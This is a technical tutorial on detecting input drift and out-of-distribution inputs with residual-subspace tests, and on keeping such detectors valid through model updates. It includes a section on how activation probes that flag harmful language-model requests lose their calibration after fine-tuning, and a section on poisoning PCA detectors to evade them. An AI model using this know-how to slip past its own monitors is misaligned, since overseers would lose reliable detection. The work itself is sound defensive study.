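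Mahalanobis distance was the best single-input score for this shift on the ResNet-18, with an AUROC of 77.3%. All six scores had an FPR95 above 80%, which is poor whichever class counts as positive. Almansour and Tonguz also ran statistical tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with larger windows, although the Cramér–von Mises test already detected most shifts with 16 images.

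These detection rates count only windows that contain shifted images, so a test that raised an alarm on every window would have a perfect detection rate. An engineer considering such a test should also run it on windows of unshifted inputs to measure how often it raises false alarms.

In the running example, a drift of 0.3 units raises the average of 16 scores by 2.7 standard errors and the average of 64 by 5.4. At a 5% false alarm rate, a test on the average of 16 scores detects the drift about 82% of the time, compared with 17% for a single input. The drawback is the wait for the window to fill. A drone that takes an image every second fills a window of 64 in about a minute, but a clinic that sees 16 patients a day needs four days.

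### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

The alarm rate is a poor measure of how much drift harms accuracy. Both deepfake detectors trained on the 2019 benchmark made the most errors on ASVspoof 5, yet the monitor flagged about as many recordings there as on the 2019 benchmark. On In-the-Wild, the detectors made fewer errors, but the monitor flagged about three times as many.

The classifier's weights W can be used to get a first indication of whether a drift matters. If the mean moves only along directions that don't affect the logits, the model gives the same answers, though the residual test may raise more alarms. An engineer can estimate the new mean μ′ from recent inputs and compute Wᵀ(μ′ − μ), the average change in the logits. A value near zero suggests the shift in the mean does no harm. However, the calculation leaves out changes in variance and can't detect new kinds of input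 that produce familiar logits.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between classifiers instead. Suppose that one cat-and-dog classifier relies on the ears and another on the fur, and both do well on the original photographs. If the pictures get brighter and the two still agree, the change is probably harmless. If a new breed arrives with doglike ears and catlike fur, they disagree, and at least one of them must be wrong. Their method, D3M, applies this idea in three steps:

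1. Train the model with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over the logits instead of fixed values. Sampling from it gives many sets of predictions, as if from many slightly different classifiers.
2. Take a batch of held-out ordinary inputs and draw several sets of predictions. For each set, compute the share of inputs on which it differs from the model's usual answer, and record the largest share. Repeat this for many batches.
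3. In use, compute the same maximum for each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a high quantile of the recorded values, such as the 90th percentile for a 10% false alarm rate.

The second and third steps need no labels, and the third doesn't need the training data either. Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with several other methods on shifts that were known to lower accuracy. Detectron, an older disagreement method, has to train further classifiers during monitoring and needs the original training data to do so. Relative Mahalanobis distance is a variant of the feature distance. The table gives detection rates in per cent for batches of 50 inputs:

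| Harmful shift | D3M | Detectron | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| New photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 | 74 | 83 | 4 |
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 69 | 82 | 66 |

For the new photographs, the feature distance raised an alarm in only 4% of batches, less than the 10% expected by chance, so a harmful shift can leave that distance almost unchanged. D3M was also unreliable on small batches. With ten inputs, its detection rates for the three shifts were 89%, 40% and 38%. With 50 inputs, its detection rate for the heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs.

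A method like this also has to avoid raising alarms when drift does no harm. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on later records in half-year steps. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods raised alarms.

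The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to correct labels stays the same. If a new treatment saves patients whose records look exactly like those of patients who used to die, the sampled classifiers will all agree and be wrong. The result also depends on how flexible the classifiers are. Very flexible ones can disagree almost anywhere outside the training data, so nearly every drift looks harmful. Classifiers that are very simple can agree on a wrong answer.

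If the team can get labels for even 100 recent inputs, comparing the model's predictions with those labels is usually more informative than any of these methods. A model with a 5% error rate should make about 5 errors on 100 inputs, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so 15 errors would be clear evidence that accuracy has dropped. The main reason to monitor disagreement is that labels can take months to arrive, as with many medical outcomes.

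### Cumulative tests for gradual drift

Single-input alarms can miss gradual drift, and so can comparing each week with the one before. Suppose the residual variance in the running example grows each week by 1% of its original value. The false alarm rate rises from 5% to 5.8% in the first week, which is easily mistaken for chance, but reaches 36% after twenty weeks.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small deviations from a fixed reference. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes it among its detectors and credits the method to Page (1954). With e for the newest score and ν for the usual average, the running total g changes at each input by

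g ← max(0, g + e − ν − k).

The *slack* k is a small allowance that makes the total g fall back towards zero when nothing has changed. The test raises an alarm when g exceeds a limit h.

In the running example, ν is 0.90, and a drift of 0.3 units raises the average score by 0.09. A common choice for k is half the increase to be detected, here 0.045. With h = 1.5, independent ordinary inputs cause a false alarm about once every 10,000 inputs, while the drift causes an alarm after about 33 inputs on average. A single-input threshold with equally rare false alarms would take about 700 inputs to flag the first drifted input.

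A second total that adds ν − e − k at each step detects falling scores. With the same k and h, it would take about a dozen inputs to detect the 20% fall in residual variance that stops the single-input test from raising alarms.

The average ν has to come from held-out inputs. With 300 reference inputs, the average score is about 0.87 on the reference set and 0.93 on new ordinary inputs. This 0.06 difference is larger than the slack, so a CUSUM using the reference average would climb to its limit even without drift. Dependent inputs, such as video frames, also cause more false alarms than the calculation above suggests.

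Single-input alarms are still needed alongside CUSUM, which *OOD-RL-Bench* describes as suited to sustained shifts and weaker on isolated anomalies. In the running example, one input displaced by 1 unit scores about 1.90, above the single-input threshold of 1.13. It adds only about 0.96 to the CUSUM total, usually too little to reach the limit of 1.5, and the total then falls back over the next twenty or so ordinary inputs. An input displaced by 2 units adds nearly 4 and sets off the CUSUM alarm at once, so a single strange input looks like drift. Capping each score before adding it to the total prevents this, and the single-input test still flags the input.

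## When the model changes and the background does not

Every case of drift so far has come from a change in the inputs. A background can also go stale when the model changes, because new weights in the layers up to the chosen one change the feature vectors that the same inputs produce. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, a new version may replace all of them, and *quantisation*, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, rounds them.

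The background's directions belong to the old model's feature space, and a new model may not use the same ones, since rotating the features and the output weights together leaves every logit unchanged. Suppose a team retrains the network of the running example from scratch and its features are a randomly rotated copy of the old ones. Only about 10% of the variance would fall inside the old background. The average score of ordinary inputs would rise from 0.90 to about 37, and the test would flag almost all of them, even though the model's answers would be as good as before.

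### A new output layer on a frozen encoder

Teams often keep the lower layers (the encoder) fixed and retrain only the output layer, for example to add a class. This doesn't change the feature vectors, so a PCA background around the mean is still valid, as is its threshold.

ViM needs more care because its origin and its scaling constant α are computed from the output weights and the logits. Suppose retraining doubles every weight and constant of the cat-and-dog classifier. The origin stays the same in this case, but the airplane's largest logit rises from 10 to 20 while its virtual logit stays at 15. Its ViM score falls from 5 to −5, so a threshold of 2 no longer flags it. Recomputing α doubles it to 20, which raises the virtual logit to 30 and the score to 30 − 20 = 10. In general the origin moves too, and ViM's directions must then be refitted around the new one.

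### Principal angles and the Davis–Kahan bound

Fine-tuning the encoder usually rotates the background without replacing it completely. *Principal angles* measure this rotation. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) defines them as the angles whose cosines are the singular values of VᵀV′, where the columns of V and V′ are the directions of the old and new backgrounds. Two ten-dimensional backgrounds have ten principal angles, and the comparison of PCA with Outlier Pursuit used the largest.

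Suppose fine-tuning turns each of the ten wide directions in the running example by 10°, towards ten different narrow ones. The average score of ordinary inputs under the old background becomes

0.90 + 10 × (4 − 0.01) × sin²(10°) ≈ 2.10,

and about 98% of them exceed the threshold of 1.13. A turn of only 3° raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 21%.

The Davis–Kahan bound limits how far a background can turn when the covariance matrix changes from Σ to Σ′. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it for the largest principal angle Θ as

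sin Θ ≤ 2‖Σ′ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Here ‖Σ′ − Σ‖ is the largest change in variance along any single direction, λₖ is the variance along the last direction inside the old background, and λₖ₊₁ is the variance along the first direction outside it. The difference λₖ − λₖ₊₁ is the *eigengap*. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares the eigengap to signal strength and the change in covariance to noise.

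In the running example the eigengap is 3.99. The 10° turn changes the variance by at most 0.69 along any direction, so the bound allows an angle of up to about 20°, twice the true one. In practice the gap is often much smaller. If λₖ is 0.05 and λₖ₊₁ is 0.04, a change of 0.005 in the variance is enough for the bound to allow any angle. But even if these two directions swapped places, the average score would rise by only 0.01.

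The size of an angle is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the change is harmful. The drift formula from the previous section, computed with the new model's mean and covariance, is a better guide because it weights each rotation by the variance involved and includes movement of the mean, which the angles leave out.

### Flagged but handled, forgotten but familiar

Suppose a team fine-tunes the encoder of the cat-and-dog classifier so that it also recognises rabbits, but leaves the background unchanged. The model now labels rabbits correctly, but the test may still flag them because the reference set contains none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) describes this situation, in which OOD inputs become in-distribution as the model learns new classes.

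Fine-tuning on new data can also make a model worse at what it used to do. If the new training set contains few cats, the model may start to label some cats as dogs. When the feature vectors of these cats move towards those of dogs along directions inside the background, the residual stays small and the test does not flag them. The model now misclassifies these inputs even though the reference set contains many similar ones.

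The second error is probably more dangerous, because reviewers will notice a queue full of rabbits but will never see the cats. Refitting the background to the same reference inputs doesn't correct this error, because those inputs include the forgotten cats, which would then count as ordinary. Finding the forgotten cats requires old inputs with labels.

Benchmarks for models that keep learning do not show how large these errors become. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) recalibrates its detectors after each task and updates the class means and covariance used for Mahalanobis distance, so it never tests a detector fitted to an earlier version of the model. No published study appears to fit a residual test to one version of a model and then evaluate it on the next without changing the background or threshold. The closest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders and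 probes in language models.

### Sparse autoencoders on changed models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on base language models and applied them to chat models fine-tuned from those base models. On Mistral 7B, they replaced the chat model's features with reconstructions from the base model's autoencoder and measured how well the chat model still predicted text. On a scale where 100% means no loss, the base model's autoencoder reached 98.85% and one trained on the chat model reached 99.01%.

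By that measure almost nothing was lost, but a residual test depends on the reconstruction error itself. The average squared error of the old autoencoder was 1,014 on the base model and 1,327 on the chat model, an increase of 31%. In the running example, a 20% increase in residual variance raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 36%.

The table shows the share of the features' variance that an old autoencoder left unexplained before and after a model change. The first three rows come from Kissane and colleagues' experiments. The others come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which set some of a model's weights to zero, either the smallest ones ("magnitude") or those chosen by a method called Wanda.

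| Model and change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 32% | 39% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, base to chat | 26% | 41% |
| Gemma v1 2B, base to chat | 22% | about 1,600% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% pruned (Wanda) | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% pruned (magnitude) | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% pruned (Wanda) | 27% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% pruned (magnitude) | 27% | 37% |

On Gemma v1, the reconstruction was far worse than predicting the mean. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights. An engineer can check that difference without running any inputs.

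*How Pruning Reshapes Features* treats 2.4% as a remarkably good result for Gemma 3, and it may be good enough for interpreting the model. For a residual test, however, it means that the average residual has roughly doubled. A background that fits tightly makes anomalies easier to detect, but it also makes the test more sensitive to changes in the model. The Gemma 2 autoencoder left so much unexplained before pruning that the effect of the milder pruning was hardly noticeable.

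The chat-model figures in the table also exclude tokens (words or parts of words) with exceptionally long feature vectors, which make up less than 1% of all tokens. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the average squared error on the Mistral chat model rose from 1,327 to more than 700,000. A few inputs can therefore raise the average enough to suggest a complete breakdown, so the share of inputs above the threshold is worth recording too.

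In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the data. They trained autoencoders on six base models using web text, then measured the unexplained variance. Switching the base models' input from web text to chat conversations raised it by about 5%, and running the same conversations through the chat models added another 2–3%. Someone who compared only the first and last measurements would have attributed the increase to the model, although most of it came from the data.

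Similar feature vectors are weak evidence that a background still fits. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and found that the average cosine similarity between old and new feature vectors stayed at 0.96 or above. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are 16° apart, and 7.8% of the new vector's squared length is perpendicular to the old one. In the running example, where the average squared length is 40.9, that is 3.2. If most of it fell outside the background, nearly every input would raise an alarm.

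The sparse codes changed much more than the feature vectors. In a late layer of one fine-tuned model, the feature vectors still had a cosine of 0.96, but the codes from the old autoencoder had a cosine of only 0.557. This matters for SAID and class activation profiles because they compare a new input's code with stored averages.

### Probes keep their ranking but lose their threshold

A probe is a linear classifier applied to a model's features, for example to detect harmful requests. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models and tested the same probes after twelve kinds of model update. The AUROC fell by at least five percentage points in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, in 43% after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, and in 54% after QLoRA, which combines the two. Probes retrained on the updated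 models recovered most of the loss, so the information was mostly still in the features but encoded differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found losses of 8 to 10 points after fine-tuning a Qwen model, and no comparable drop after quantisation alone.

Other probes ranked prompts about as well after the model changed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes from four base models to their chat versions and to versions trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points on the main test set. The angle did not predict how much the AUROC changed.

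Duan read the features of the last token at six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and chose the layer where detection worked best. These differences and the different kinds of fine-tuning may each explain part of the disagreement.

A threshold can fail after a model update even if the AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model. When the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Between two later chat versions of Mistral, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and the AUROC by 0.4 points. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset, and fell by more than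 half in one. None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria, which use only the AUROC.

A residual test is probably more fragile than a probe, because it responds to movement along every direction outside the background, while a probe responds to movement along only one. Shire and Kim found that 100 steps of fine-tuning Mistral 7B on general instructions moved the average feature vector of harmless prompts by 17.5 standard deviations in total, or about 0.27 for each of its 4,096 features. The movement was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, and even at the worst layer the probe's false alarm rate was only 1.4 times its target.

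If features are scaled to a variance of 1 and the background explains 95% of the variance, the average residual score is about 0.05 × 4,096 = 205. The same movement could raise that score by as much as 17.5² ≈ 306, depending on how much of the movement lies outside the background. An update that hardly affects a probe could therefore more than double the average score.

Quantisation may also harm a residual test more than it harms probes. Suppose rounding adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every direction in the running example. In the wide directions, the noise is only 2.5% of the ordinary spread, so the model's answers would barely change. In the narrow directions, it increases the variance by a quarter, which raises the average score from 0.90 to 1.13 and the false alarm rate to about 46%.

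Other evidence suggests that quantisation can change a model's features without reducing its accuracy. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) found that models that kept their classification accuracy after quantisation returned a different top search result for 14% to 46% of queries. On OOD detection, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that mild quantisation widened the gap between ID and OOD confidence in an image-and-text model and that aggressive quantisation narrowed it. The paper measured confidence scores, not residuals.

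### Training a new model to match the old one

Image search has a similar problem. A search system stores a feature vector for every picture, and a new model makes all of them useless unless the operator recomputes them. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) instead trains the new model so that its vectors can be compared directly with the stored ones. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, warn that this constraint can make the new model significantly worse. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) trains the new model together with a small function that converts its vectors into the old format.

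With such a function, a residual test could keep its background and score the converted vectors. But these methods are designed to preserve the results of searches and other tasks, which can stay the same even when small variations outside the background change. Conversion errors will also add to the residual.

Shire and Kim's results give reason for caution about reusing an old probe and threshold on a new model. They fitted maps from the new model's features back to the old model's, using the same prompts in both, and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The ranking stayed intact in every case, but the false alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression maps and in 13 of 27 with maps restricted to rotations. Duan had reported that the same kind of repair fixed all 111 stale probes that needed it, but judged success by the AUROC.

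Another problem applies only to OOD detection. Fitting the map to ordinary inputs does not determine where it sends unfamiliar ones, so it could send them into the background.

### The replay check

When the alarm rate changes, the engineer needs to know whether the model or the data caused it. The replay check compares the two directly:

1. Keep the raw reference and calibration inputs, since stored feature vectors are useless for a new model. Store each input's residual score under the original model as well.
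2. After every update, run these inputs through the current model and score them with the old background.
3. Compare the new scores with the stored ones, input by input, and count how many exceed the old threshold. The calibration inputs matter most here, since the scores of the reference inputs were too small from the start.
4. Compare the replayed calibration scores with those of recent live inputs.

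If the calibration inputs score differently when replayed through the new model, the model caused the change. If their scores stay the same and only the live scores change, the cause is the data. Suppose the calibration scores averaged 0.90 under the old model and average 1.08 under the new one, and live scores now average 1.30. Of the 0.40 increase from 0.90 to 1.30, 0.18 comes from the model and 0.22 from the data.

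The comparison is very sensitive because each input serves as its own control. If all ten background directions turn by 1°, the average score rises by only 0.012. With 1,000 inputs, that increase is about two standard errors if the engineer compares two separate samples, but about 17 if the engineer runs the same inputs through both models.

Shire and Kim tested a similar check. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and counted how many scored above the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the count identified 94% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and it correctly cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on the AUROC identified 2% of the cases with such a change. Some errors are inevitable with a 1% threshold because only about ten of 1,000 prompts exceed it.

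The replayed inputs should pass through the complete deployed system, including any resizing of images or standard text added around a prompt. Some of the model releases in Shire and Kim's study changed that standard text along with the weights, and anyone who left it out of the check would have attributed the effect to the data. Tiny differences in the features are normal. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of graphics card, the features were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false alarm rate changed by less than 0.3%. Replaying the inputs regularly, such as once a day, also reveals updates that a supplier has not announced.

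An unchanged replay has several possible blind spots:

- **Forgotten inputs.** The scores don't show whether the model's answers are still right. If the stored inputs have labels, comparing the answers with them takes little extra work and would reveal the forgotten cats.
- **Movement inside the background.** As with input drift, this shows only in Hotelling's T² or the feature vectors themselves.
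- **Missed anomalies.** Ordinary inputs can keep their scores while the features of unfamiliar ones collapse into the background. Replaying the OOD inputs from the acceptance test would show this for the kinds of anomaly it contains.
- **Inputs unlike the stored ones.** An update may change how the model processes night-time photographs and leave daytime ones alone. If the stored inputs are all from daytime, the replay stays the same, the live scores change, and the data get the blame.

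If the team still has the old model, it can address the last case by running recent live inputs through both versions. If the inputs' scores differ, the update is at least partly responsible. Galichin and colleagues did the equivalent by passing the same chat conversations through both the base model and the chat model.

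## Updating the background without absorbing the anomalies

Updating a stale background can stop the false alarms it causes, but the updated test will accept inputs that resemble the new data, including any anomalies in it. The table lists the options from least to most risky. "Vetted" inputs are those a person has checked and found ordinary. Class labels are needed only if the score uses class means.

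| Option | What it needs | What it repairs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the threshold | About 1,000 vetted recent inputs | The false alarm rate | A background that no longer fits stays in use |
| Refit on vetted data | Several thousand vetted inputs, stored in raw form | A moved or rotated background, and the false alarm rate | Mistakes in vetting, and delay |
| Refit on a sliding window | Stored recent inputs and regular refits | The same, without people | Anomalies that last long enough become ordinary |
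| Update continuously | A little computation per input, no stored inputs | The same, with the least delay | The same, with no record of what the background absorbed |

### Recalibrating or refitting

A new threshold is enough when the residuals have only grown or shrunk. If the variance in all ninety narrow directions of the running example rises by 20%, raising the threshold from 1.13 to 1.36 restores the false alarm rate of 5%.

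Raising the threshold is a poor way to correct for a background that has rotated. When all ten wide directions tilt by 10°, the threshold has to rise to about 3.2 to bring false alarms back to 5%. The test then catches only about 39% of inputs displaced by 1 unit along an unaffected narrow direction. With a refitted background and the original threshold of 1.13, it would catch almost all of them.

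After a model change, the engineer may already have vetted inputs, and can run the stored reference and calibration inputs through the new model and refit the background to the results. After input drift, people have to vet recent inputs, and they should check the model's answers at the same time. If a hospital's new scanner produces images that the model misreads, refitting to those images would silence useful alarms.

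### Sliding windows

A sliding-window method refits the background at regular intervals to the most recent inputs, usually without checking them first. In the broken-camera example, the camera's inputs lay 30 units out along one direction. Once they make up about 0.45% of the window, the variance in that direction exceeds 4, and PCA with k = 10 includes that direction in the background. A longer window delays this but does not prevent it if the camera stays broken.

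Leaving flagged inputs out of the window raises the false alarm rate if the engineer also recalibrates the threshold on what remains. The accepted inputs lack the top 5% of ordinary scores, so their 95th percentile is too low, and the new threshold flags 9.75% of ordinary inputs. After ten such rounds, the false alarm rate is 43%, even though nothing has drifted. The calibration data should therefore exclude only the inputs that people have confirmed as OOD.

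*Pursuit of Low-Rank Models of Time-Varying Matrices* (Akhriev, Marecek and Simonetto, 2020) describes a method for video that filters each new frame to keep anomalies out of the background. The method computes a threshold from all the frame's residuals, then discards the measurements whose residuals exceed it. The remaining measurements enter a window of 35 frames, to which the method fits a background of rank 4.

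There is also a proven bound on how far the fit can lag behind. If the fitting error changes by at most e between frames, and each update leaves at most a share η of the remaining gap, the gap eventually stays below ηe/(1 − η), or 9e when η = 0.9. The bound covers only how well the background fits the data in the window, so it offers no protection if anomalies have entered it.

### One step of recursive PCA

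Recursive PCA updates the background after every input. Li, Yue and colleagues, in *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring*, developed it for factories, where slow, normal changes cause false alarms under a fixed model. They update the correlation matrix, but the idea is easier to see with the covariance matrix Σ. For a new feature vector z and the current mean μ, one step is:

1. Compute the deviation d = z − μ.
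2. Replace μ with μ + βd.
3. Replace Σ with (1 − β)(Σ + βddᵀ).
4. Recompute the k leading eigenvectors of Σ, which form the new background, and derive a new threshold from the remaining eigenvalues.

β is the weight of the newest input, and 1 − β is the *forgetting factor*. The background depends mainly on about the last 1/β inputs. Because ddᵀ changes Σ along only one direction, fast methods can update the eigenvectors without recomputing them from scratch.

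### How fast to forget

Suppose the gradual drift from the earlier example, which raises the false alarm rate to 36% over twenty weeks, happens at a clinic that processes 1,000 inputs a week. The table compares two values of β:

| | β = 0.001 | β = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | About 1,000 inputs | About 100,000 inputs |
| False alarm rate after twenty weeks | 5.7% | 31% |
| Consecutive broken-camera inputs needed to enter the background | 5 | About 450 |

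Fast forgetting keeps up with the drift, but five bad inputs in a row are enough to change the background. Slow forgetting keeps the background stable through a long burst of bad inputs but hardly reduces the false alarms. A permanent fault that affects 1% of inputs gets into the background at either rate, because the variance along its direction eventually approaches 9.

Using several update rates can ease this trade-off. *Improved RPCA method based on variable forgetting factor* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) varies the forgetting factor and uses different factors for different parameters, to avoid both false alarms under drift and missed weak faults. In the clinic, only the size of the residuals changes, so a fast rate for the threshold and a slow one for the directions would work well. *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection* instead proposes updating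 only when false alarms increase and the operators know that the process has no fault. This is safer, but it requires someone to establish that there is no fault.

### A robust tracker

GRASTA, which He, Balzano and Lui (2011) introduced in *Online Robust Subspace Tracking from Partial Information*, limits how much any single feature can pull on the background. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the current background, and z is the new feature vector, measured from a fixed origin. One step works as follows:

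1. Find the coefficients w that minimise ‖z − Uw‖₁, the sum of the absolute deviations. This takes a few tens of iterations.
2. Form a vector t with +1 for each feature above the fit, −1 for each feature below it, and a value in between where the fit is exact. Remove any part of t that lies inside the background and scale the rest to length 1 to get g.
3. Let u = Uw/‖w‖ be the background direction that the input uses. Replace it with u cos θ + g sin θ and leave the rest of the background unchanged. The angle θ grows with the step size and with the length of w.

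Since t records only the sign of each feature's deviation, a feature that is 30 units off has no more influence than one that is 0.1 units off. In a simulation, He and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the observed entries at every 500th step. This badly disrupted an otherwise similar tracker that minimised squared deviations, while GRASTA continued to track accurately.

Like principal component pursuit, the protection is strongest when an anomaly affects few features. An anomaly that changes most features can distort w as well, and many similar anomalies can shift the background by repeatedly moving it in the same direction.

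The step size plays the role of β. GRASTA increases it when successive updates point in the same direction, which usually means that the background is far from the data. A burst of similar anomalies can also align the updates, so GRASTA may take its largest steps when it should leave the background unchanged.

GRASTA needs little compute or memory. For the running example, a step with 20 iterations takes roughly 130,000 operations, and the algorithm stores little more than the background itself. *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (2015), a review, explains that subspace trackers discard each observation after processing it. Nobody can later inspect which inputs changed the background, so the engineer should save a copy of the background at regular intervals, along with a random sample of inputs.

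### Attackers who poison the background

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated three schemes for poisoning a detector that uses PCA residuals to find attacks on large computer networks. Each scheme substantially improved an attacker's chance of evading detection. The attacker adds extra traffic, called chaff, while the detector is collecting its training data. PCA then includes the direction of the planned attack in the background, so the attack leaves only a small residual.

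In the running example, an attacker who controls 1% of the reference inputs must place them about 20 units out to displace a genuine background direction, while one who controls 5% must place them only about 9 units out. The broken camera has the same effect by accident. Keeping more principal components does not help, because each one adds a direction in which an attack leaves no residual.

To counter poisoning, these studies replaced PCA with a robust estimate of the subspace. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the resulting detector resisted poisoning and had a much lower false alarm rate than ordinary PCA on poisoned data. Robust methods tolerate only a limited share of outliers, as the conditions for Outlier Pursuit showed, so they work best combined with vetting.

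### When a detector selects its own data

A detector that chooses the data for its own updates can corrupt them without an attacker. Balachandran studied detectors that store recent inputs in a memory and score new inputs by their similarity to it. One type keeps a memory of supposed OOD inputs and adds a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs that look most unfamiliar, even if the whole batch is ordinary. Similar ordinary inputs then look more suspicious, so more of them enter the memory later.

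Let ρ be the share of the memory that is there by mistake. Balachandran models the expected share of mistakes among new additions as a + bρ. The constant a covers mistakes that happen regardless of what the memory contains, and b measures the feedback. The memory stops changing on average when the additions contain the same share of mistakes as the memory, so ρ = a + bρ, which gives

ρ = a/(1 − b).

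This holds when b is below 1 and the result is at most 1. Otherwise the mistakes take over the whole memory.

For a stream with 10% OOD inputs, Balachandran measured a = 0.17 and b = 0.77. Suppose the memory starts without mistakes and the detector replaces all of it in each round. The wrong share is 17% after the first round, 0.17 + 0.77 × 0.17 = 30% after the second and 40% after the third, and it settles at 0.17/0.23 = 74%. The measurements for other streams give:

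| OOD share of the stream | a | b | Wrong share of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The memory performs worst when anomalies are rare, but feedback contributes little in that case, since b is only 0.03. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector stores the most suspicious 10%, at least nine in ten stored inputs must be ordinary. Storing only inputs that meet a fixed standard of evidence, instead of a fixed share of all inputs, would avoid most of these mistakes.

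In experiments covering 96 combinations of models and datasets, Balachandran compared each self-updating detector with the same detector using a frozen memory. When OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, updating lowered the AUROC by an average of 16.3 percentage points. (The abstract gives this figure as a maximum, but the results report it as a mean.) A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 11.4 points.

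Balachandran also reports that the theory predicted the critical OOD share, at which half the memory is wrong, in every combination. This only weakly supports the theory, because the critical share was about 1%, the lowest share tested, and predictions within a factor of about three counted as correct.

Detectors that store supposedly ordinary inputs, as a self-updating background does, are more relevant to a residual test. They lost only 2.6 points on average. But updating also gained little, since adding thousands of genuinely ordinary inputs changed the AUROC by less than 0.5 points. These detectors used nearest-neighbour distances, so the figures for a PCA residual may differ.

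### Judging additions against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, uses a fixed score to compare each candidate for the memory with a fixed *reserve* of known ordinary inputs, so the memory has no influence on what enters it. With the preprint's settings, an input needs a conformal p-value of about 0.6% or less to enter the memory of OOD inputs. The share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1% in 4,800 standard runs, but was above 90% in detectors without this check.

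WARDEN avoids the loss in AUROC by design, because it ranks inputs only by the fixed score. The memory affects only a second alarm, which added nothing to the median detection rate. Splitting the permitted false alarms between the two alarms lowered detection by a median of 11 percentage points compared with using the fixed score alone. The check makes updating safe, but the experiments showed no benefit from updating this kind of memory.

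When deciding which new inputs to add to the background, the engineer can measure their residuals from a frozen, vetted background instead of the latest one, so that anomalies already absorbed don't make it easier for others to enter. But a frozen background goes stale, and after enough drift the check would reject inputs that should be added to the background.

### Recalibrating without labels

Balachandran also proposes CDC, a way to reset the threshold using unlabelled recent inputs. Suppose at most 20% of them are OOD and the target false alarm rate is 10%. Then at least 8,000 of 10,000 recent inputs are ordinary. If the threshold flags the 800 highest scores, the false alarm rate is at most 800/8,000 = 10%, even if every flagged input is ordinary. In general, for a target rate α and an upper limit π on the OOD share, the threshold should flag a share α(1 − π) of all inputs.

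The limit on the OOD share can be a fixed assumption, such as "never more than 20%", or an estimate. To estimate it, CDC computes each recent input's p-value against the old calibration set and counts the p-values above ½. If 1,900 of 4,000 are above ½, instead of the 2,000 expected if none of the inputs were OOD, the estimated OOD share is 1 − 1,900/2,000 = 5%. CDC then adds a margin for chance.

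Drift that raises the scores of ordinary inputs makes this estimate too high, which is safe. The estimate can be too low if many OOD inputs score like ordinary ones, or if drift lowers the scores, as blur sometimes does. A fixed limit is better in those cases.

In 1,695 tests where the old threshold flagged at least 12% of ordinary inputs instead of the target 10%, CDC never exceeded the target and flagged 4.2% on average. It kept a median of 67% of the detections that a threshold set with labelled data would have made. The old threshold's excess false alarms probably came more from overfitting than from drift, so these tests are not a good measure of how well CDC works in a changing environment.

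CDC also needs a lot of data for strict targets, because it allows for chance variation in the threshold as well. With a 1% target at 95% confidence, CDC can't raise an alarm until it has more than 20,000 recent inputs. Checking a smaller set of inputs by hand may be easier for such a target.

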